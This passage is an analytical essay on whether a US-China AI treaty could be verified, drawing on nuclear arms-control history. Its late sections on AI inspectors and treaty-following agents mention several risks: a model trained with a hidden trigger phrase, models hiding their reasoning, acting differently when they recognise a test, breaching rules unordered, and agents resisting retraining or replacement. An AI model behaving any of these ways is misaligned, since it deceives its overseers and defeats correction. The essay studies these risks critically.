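The tradeoff is more severe for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the economy use them. Inspectors need to get closer when the uses look alike, and they will see more that has nothing to do with the treaty when the technology is widely used.

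| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships: agreements that relied on intelligence or limited access |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems since 1970: almost no agreements |

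Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". American and Soviet negotiators ended up there when they tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused and could not find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban would reveal too much about other military and civilian space systems.

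Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect its problems to be "insurmountable". An AI data centre seems to belong there. Its chips can switch between commercial and intelligence work with no outward sign, and a monitor who looked closely enough to tell which was running could learn a great deal about both.

Their verdict applies best to a treaty on military AI, though. If states had to declare every very large training run, whatever its purpose, nobody would need to separate military from civilian work. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when governments could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles. Violations would have been easy to see, but the ban would have done enormous harm to civilian life. Declaring a training run is a much smaller burden than giving up cars. Inspectors would still need to measure the size of each run without learning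 its contents. A commentary in Lawfare argues that privacy-preserving computation could do this, though nobody has shown that it would work against a government determined to defeat it.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other states could then watch for harmful actions without looking inside anyone's systems. But they would detect a violation only after it had done damage.

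### Who decides how much is enough?

Rivals that accept some inspections still have to agree on how many. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from the seismologists. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes each as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides also had other differences, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

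Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Gallagher argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards but does not determine which one to adopt. Her example is decoupling, which means muffling a nuclear test by conducting it in an underground cavity. Decoupling was possible, but its usefulness to a cheating state depended on uncertain assumptions, including what other traces the state would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheating state and said that any remaining chance of evasion ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult decoupling would be and what would happen to a state caught trying it. Both sides made sound technical points, but neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

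A treaty on large training runs would raise the same arguments. Governments would have to decide how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly they must detect it, and how to count a run split between several sites. Opponents could present each imagined evasion as proof that the treaty was unverifiable, and sometimes they would be right.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and the nuclear policy specialist James McKeon advise people working on AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking. They say domestic and international politics have been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. Their advice is easier to follow when a state can survive a missed violation, such as a few extra warheads. If a single hidden training run might give a rival lasting superiority, planning for the worst case is not obviously a mistake.

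The strictness of verification has depended more on political conditions than on how dangerous the weapons are. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. START I scored highest at 59, followed by New START at 57, INF at 54 and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal at 49. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, although few weapons are more dangerous than biological ones. The researchers think the American-Soviet scores are high because each side had the same reason and ability to demand strict checks from the other. They produced the scores at a two-day research event, using weights they chose themselves, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. For AI, they expect reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events, because deep access to systems and training data would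 be much harder to justify.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks technology that lets inspectors see more while intruding less could make matters worse, even though it seems to offer a way out of the tradeoff. The test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size and let monitors follow it. Its purpose is early warning, and neither country would have to stop developing AI.

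Even if the chips in a data centre send the monitors only short, regular statements that the work stayed within the rules, the timing of those statements over several months may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Gaps may reveal how often its chips fail. An AI system could combine these clues with power readings, satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records to estimate when the next model will be ready. The monitoring state can store all the data and analyse it again in ten years with better AI.

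Daley argues that these fears reinforce each other. A state worried about spying releases less data. Its rival then becomes less sure that the state is complying, and sceptics there demand stricter checks, which renew the worry about spying. Better AI analysis makes monitors better both at finding violations and at inferring secrets from whatever they receive. This speeds up the cycle, so a stronger monitoring system can make agreement harder to reach.

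INF's negotiators avoided a similar spiral by asking for less, but they only had to protect missile designs from a sensor at a single gate. Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they shouldn't see would not be enough. Before a treaty begins, technical staff would test how much information leaks when someone questions the system repeatedly or combines its answers with other information.

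Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, far less than a treaty would require. The filter also covers only the official channel, so it cannot stop a national intelligence agency from drawing conclusions from its own satellite images and intercepts.

### Reasons not to sign

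Everything so far assumes that both states want a deal, but Daley concedes that one of them may not. A country that expects its lead in AI to bring a lasting, decisive advantage loses by giving its rival early warning, while the rival gains. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is still possible because the weaker side can make concessions worth as much as the leader expects to win. But it is hard to think of anything China or the United States could offer the other to give up permanent superiority, or to see why the leader would trust the offer. Monitoring makes most sense while neither country is sure that a lead would last.

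*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, predicts that China would sign a treaty and cheat. Dodge and Hochberg argue that courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not, which would give China time to catch up. They add that AI cannot be counted or capped as missiles were, because the same model can write a legal brief and plan a cyberattack with no visible change. Instead of a treaty, they propose denying China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access.

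If China is likely to cheat, that is a reason to reject a treaty based on trust, but not a treaty that could catch cheating in time. Their case therefore depends on verification being impossible, and the history they cite does not settle whether it is. Germany broke the Versailles Treaty's limits on its forces after the First World War, and, as they say, the other powers knew and did nothing. Coe and Vaynman found that both Britain and France thought the inspections in Germany had worked while they lasted. Versailles failed because nobody acted on the evidence, rather than because of the inspections, and that is a serious warning for an AI treaty too.

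Denying China the technology also depends on tracking chips, and Dodge and Hochberg point to weak enforcement. Singapore has charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the West's hold on the key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. If those estimates are right, the United States may have more to offer in a negotiation now than later.

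### Has willingness grown in 2026?

Panda and McKeon recommend doing the technical work before a treaty is politically possible. For the test ban, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system. Its members worked through some of the worst years of the Cold War, so technical cooperation can come before political agreement. Daley warns that twenty years is too long for AI, and that the group worked within an established arms control system.

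The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was quicker. The United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. But the experiment took place after the INF Treaty, when relations had already improved, so it is better evidence of what scientists can do with political backing than without it.

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo has an interest in the matter because it builds such tools, and it is now building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns of the work on a single rack of chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and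 publishes the results, including the failures. The developers' appeal matters because the secrets at stake are largely theirs, but a request for research money does not commit anyone to admit inspectors.

The two governments have moved more cautiously. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. The United States did not at first issue a matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks, Global Times' *China,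 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

Days later, when Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither includes any verification or enforcement, and classes both as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The talks were still due on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

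LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The two tasks overlap, because a government that cannot make its own companies keep reliable records has little reliable evidence to show a foreign inspector.

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve scholars from China and the West. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out approaches based on oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure, and discuss how the United States and China could develop verification tools that both would trust. Daley and Panda recommend this sort of early joint work, but Shih, Song and colleagues say that finding arrangements the two countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

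## Could an AI system do the inspecting or enforce the treaty?

AI could do three jobs in a treaty between rivals. It could analyse satellite and sensor data, inspect secrets and report only a verdict, or keep a state's own actions within the treaty's terms. A state would hardly need to trust its rival's AI analyst, because it could use its own. But it would have to rely on an AI inspector for evidence, and on an AI enforcer for compliance itself.

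### An analyst of satellite images

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed that the United States and Russia keep New START's limits after the treaty expired and check them by satellite, since Russia would no longer admit inspectors. States that rely on national technical means promise only not to obstruct each other's satellites. Under what the paper calls "cooperative technical means", they would also make their weapons easier for those satellites to observe. The monitoring side would name a missile silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door as the satellite passed over. Submarine crews would open their missile hatches in port. Mobile launchers and bombers would carry codes that analysts could read in satellite images.

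AI would do much of the routine monitoring. Radar satellites can image an air base at night and through cloud, and software can count the aircraft, sort them by type, and compare successive images to find which have moved. Morić and Korda expect that if inspectors ever returned, this monitoring would let them make fewer visits.

The method works best on large objects. In two months of 2021, analysts outside government found hundreds of new missile silos in northern China. Smaller details are harder to interpret. In one commercial image of a submarine with open hatches, the five visible bumps could be missile canisters or just water seals. Government satellites take sharper images, but even a perfect image of uncovered re-entry vehicles would not show which were nuclear and which were decoys. Morić and Korda accept that satellites would at first catch cheating less often than inspectors do.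 Their best evidence is that in January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended New START, American officials were still highly confident that it had not gone far above the limits, though they did not have the same confidence about a few extra warheads.

Each government could run its own software on its own images and have people check every alarm, as human analysts already do for the test-ban network. It could also publish commercial images to support an accusation without revealing how good its own satellites are. This modestly extends what states have done since 1972, and would be the easiest of the three jobs for governments to accept. It would also help least with an AI treaty, because satellite images cannot show what a data centre is computing.

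### An inspector that reports only a verdict

A neutral AI inspector would be a much bigger departure. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) analysed Uppsala University's data on 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, but in only 53% of the multilateral ones, where international bodies did the rest.

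One treaty can contribute several mechanisms, so these are not 61 separate decisions. Convenience also explains part of the pattern. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that mutual inspection is easy for two states but not for hundreds. Still, pairs of rivals have almost always relied on their own people, and a neutral machine would have to offer something those people could not.

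An AI system could offer a limited memory, whereas human inspectors remember what they see. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that engineers can write code that keeps and sends out only the result, and that both sides can inspect every byte of that code.

Confidential computing is the main proposal for running such code on a computer that one side does not control. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

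1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign statements, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When a protected area called a secure enclave starts up, the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so that whoever runs the computer cannot read it.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the results. Any change to the software would change its fingerprint.
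4. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. If they match, one side sends in its AI model and the other sends in its test, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Both sides have to approve the code beforehand, because an enclave would protect a program that leaked secrets just as well as one that didn't. This is awkward when the code is itself secret, so Trask and colleagues propose letting the owner black out parts of it while software confirms that the hidden parts use only elementary operations that cannot send data anywhere.

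The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on a test and running it in an enclave took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including just over one minute of computing. But the "secret" model was GPT-2, which is old and public, and the "secret" test was five rows of a public biology dataset. The outside researcher could also see the model's design throughout. The pilot showed that organisations could approve code together, but, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges, it protected no real secrets.

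Harack wrote in April 2026 that this approach could be "applied at scale today", which went further than the pilot did. But Harack was referring to commercial work, and warned against relying on the technology if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests involving real secrets, run on a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested the model with unpublished questions that Google could not see. The testers could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

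That is an advance, but it would not satisfy a rival state. Opening all of Google's code to inspection was too much work, so AVERI agreed to leave some of it uninspected. Google's own services also signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues say the protection holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not conspire, but that offers little assurance if a rival government controls both.

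The pilot also relied on AVERI's staff to read and judge the model's answers. An AI inspector would have to do this inside the enclave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the science of testing AI is still at an early stage, so many important properties may be impossible to verify even if the security problems are solved.

### The device that measured warhead plutonium

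American, Russian and IAEA experts spent years on a simpler version of this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, which began in September 1996, according to a retrospective paper (Nicholas, 2023). They wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without learning anything about the weapon's design.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a planned device called the AVNG. Ordinary radiation detectors would reveal too much, so the design enclosed them in an "information barrier" that let out only yes or no. The device would check whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes was right (less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239) and whether its mass was above an agreed threshold. The design used as little software as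 possible, stored on chips that nobody could rewrite, and had no hard drives. Operators could only press simple switches. If anyone broke in during a secret measurement, the device would cut its own power and lose the data.

All this protected the host, but the inspector still had to know that a "yes" was genuine. The natural test is to measure an object with known contents, but inspectors could not check the contents of real weapon parts. They had to test the device on unclassified plutonium, which might be quite different. The designers therefore gave the AVNG an open mode, which displayed the full data, and a secure mode. The measuring computer had no information about which mode was on, so it could not be programmed to give correct results only in open mode. Secrecy also made repairs difficult. Two American prototypes developed faults that appeared only in secure mode, where engineers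 could not see the diagnostic data.

Russian and American specialists also worried about "hidden switches", which is what *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) calls anything built in to change the result on cue. Inspectors can find a hidden switch in software by reading every instruction, but they cannot rule one out in a chip because documents do not show exactly what is in the silicon. Kryukov and colleagues suggested buying ordinary parts from several manufacturers and avoiding standard computer boards, which are too complicated to check.

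Russia built the AVNG and demonstrated it in June 2009 at Sarov, one of its nuclear weapons centres. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) reports that the American observers had to stay in a conference room, following by telephone and watching a video afterwards. To check that the video was genuine, they told the operators by phone to smile and wave at the camera, and handed over objects, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in it. They also chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next. Thron and colleagues concluded that such precautions increase confidence but generally cannot make it absolute.

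The device worked, but no treaty ever used it. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, found that adversaries can design equipment together, but that doing so takes a great deal of work. The project took far too long, partly because of staff turnover, budgets and politics. The original three-way talks had ended years before the demonstration. In 2023 the American government still expected devices that measure a weapon's radiation to need another 5 to 10 years of development, HSToday reported.

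An AI inspector would be far harder to trust than the AVNG. The AVNG's designers made it simple enough to check, and it compared three measurements with fixed thresholds. An AI model has billions of parameters that nobody can read like a program, and it would have to assess open-ended evidence. It might have been trained to approve any data centre whose records contained a certain phrase, which would work like a hidden switch. A signed fingerprint would prove that the approved model was running, but it wouldn't show whether that model had been trained this way.

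Rivals might do better with two AI inspectors, one chosen by each side, working in the same sealed room. Each government would then only have to trust its own model, which is closer to how rivals have always inspected each other. Limiting the inspectors' output to a yes-or-no answer would make it hard to smuggle out secrets. But both sides would still have to trust the computers in the room, a problem the warhead experts had trouble solving.

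### An agent that refuses to break the treaty

The most ambitious proposal would build compliance into the AI that a government uses for its own work. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that obey their state except when an instruction would breach a designated treaty. Under this proposal, an agent could reason in writing before it accepts a goal or takes an action. It would look for possible conflicts with the treaty, find the relevant clause and consider how a lawyer might read it. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of a court attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse if the risk was above an agreed level.

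If the agents cannot break the treaty, inspections could perhaps be less intrusive, because a rival would have less need to see what their government tells them to do. The article also predicts that ordinary AI agents will make treaties less stable. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them or fear prosecution. An agent that was loyal but ignored the law would do none of these things, and might breach a treaty to help its government without being ordered to. Other states could not tell whether the government had intended the breach.

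*Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that an agent's written reasoning may not be the real basis for its decision, and that training that punishes bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. It also says that models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so each state's agents might read a disputed clause in that state's favour. One suggested answer is to test the agents until both sides accept their decisions, much as people judge a court by its rulings. But the article notes that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, which is the problem the AVNG's two modes were meant to solve. AI agents sometimes failed to stay within their instructions during 2026, so governments have little reason to assume that agents would follow a treaty.

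If the United States and China both promised to use only treaty-following agents, each would need trusted hardware inside the rival's data centres to check that the approved agents were the ones running. Each would also need close access to the model to check that nobody had trained a secret loyalty into them. The hardest task would be checking that the other government had no other agents, because anyone with enough chips can run a copy. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that a government could route forbidden work through another department if the treaty covered only some of its agents.

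To close that gap, inspectors would have to account for most of the country's advanced computing, which is the intrusive verification that the agents were supposed to replace. Monitoring could become less intrusive only once such a system existed. Monitors might then need to confirm only which agent was running, without reading its work.

### What happened after cheating came to light

Even perfect detection would not make a state comply. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed in 1985 that deciding whether a treaty has been broken is partly political. In nuclear arms control, inspectors report what they find, and governments decide what to do about it.

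North Korea is the clearest case of detection delaying a weapon by several years but not stopping it. After inspectors found inconsistencies in its plutonium figures in 1992, the IAEA asked to see two suspect sites. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

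The United States accused Russia of breaching the INF Treaty with a banned missile, then tried talks and later sanctions on two Russian companies. Russia denied the charge and kept the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019 because, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it had decided that the treaty no longer served American security. Ending the agreement was the only remedy left, and it freed both sides to build such missiles. Similarly, in New START's last years, Russia suspended its participation only weeks after the State Department had told Congress that Russia was not complying.

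Responses to inspectors' findings can vary widely. In Iran's case, the findings did not protect the country when it complied or lead to a predictable penalty when it did not. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, and UN sanctions followed from 2006. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Iran then began to exceed them, and the IAEA could see that it was doing so. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites soon afterwards. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel went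 to war with Iran again in February 2026.

### Could enforcement be automatic?

The 2015 Iran deal included something close to automatic enforcement. If one of its members complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no country could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions in September. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise it. Although the sanctions returned automatically, each government still chose whether to apply them.

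AI agents that handled a country's trade could in principle apply such sanctions without waiting for anyone to decide. But Russia and China disputed whether the snapback was legal. If their agents had interpreted the text as their governments did, the agents would have let the trade continue.

Automatic inspections look more promising than automatic punishments. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments tend not to request a formal challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. A false alarm would then lead only to an unnecessary inspection. If penalties were also automatic, ambiguous signals like those from Lop Nur in 2020 could lead to sanctions against a state that had done nothing wrong.

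A state could also leave the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal with three months' notice, and an agent that follows a treaty would have no reason to refuse once its state was no longer bound. A treaty could require agents to keep refusing during the notice period, which would give rivals some warning. To hold a state to its promise for longer, the agents would have to resist their own government's attempts to retrain or replace them. Governments are unlikely to deploy AI that they cannot control, and doing so would be dangerous.

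Destroying missiles was the closest thing to a self-enforcing nuclear commitment. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty, no later order could launch them, and building new ones would take years. A government could replace an AI agent that follows a treaty with an unrestricted one much faster, perhaps in minutes if it had kept a copy of the unrestricted one. It could also give the forbidden work to people, though this would become slower and more expensive as AI took over more of the state's work.

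Treaty-following agents would therefore do little to stop a government that had decided to cheat. They could still prevent breaches the government never ordered, whether by an agent acting on its own or an official exceeding their authority.
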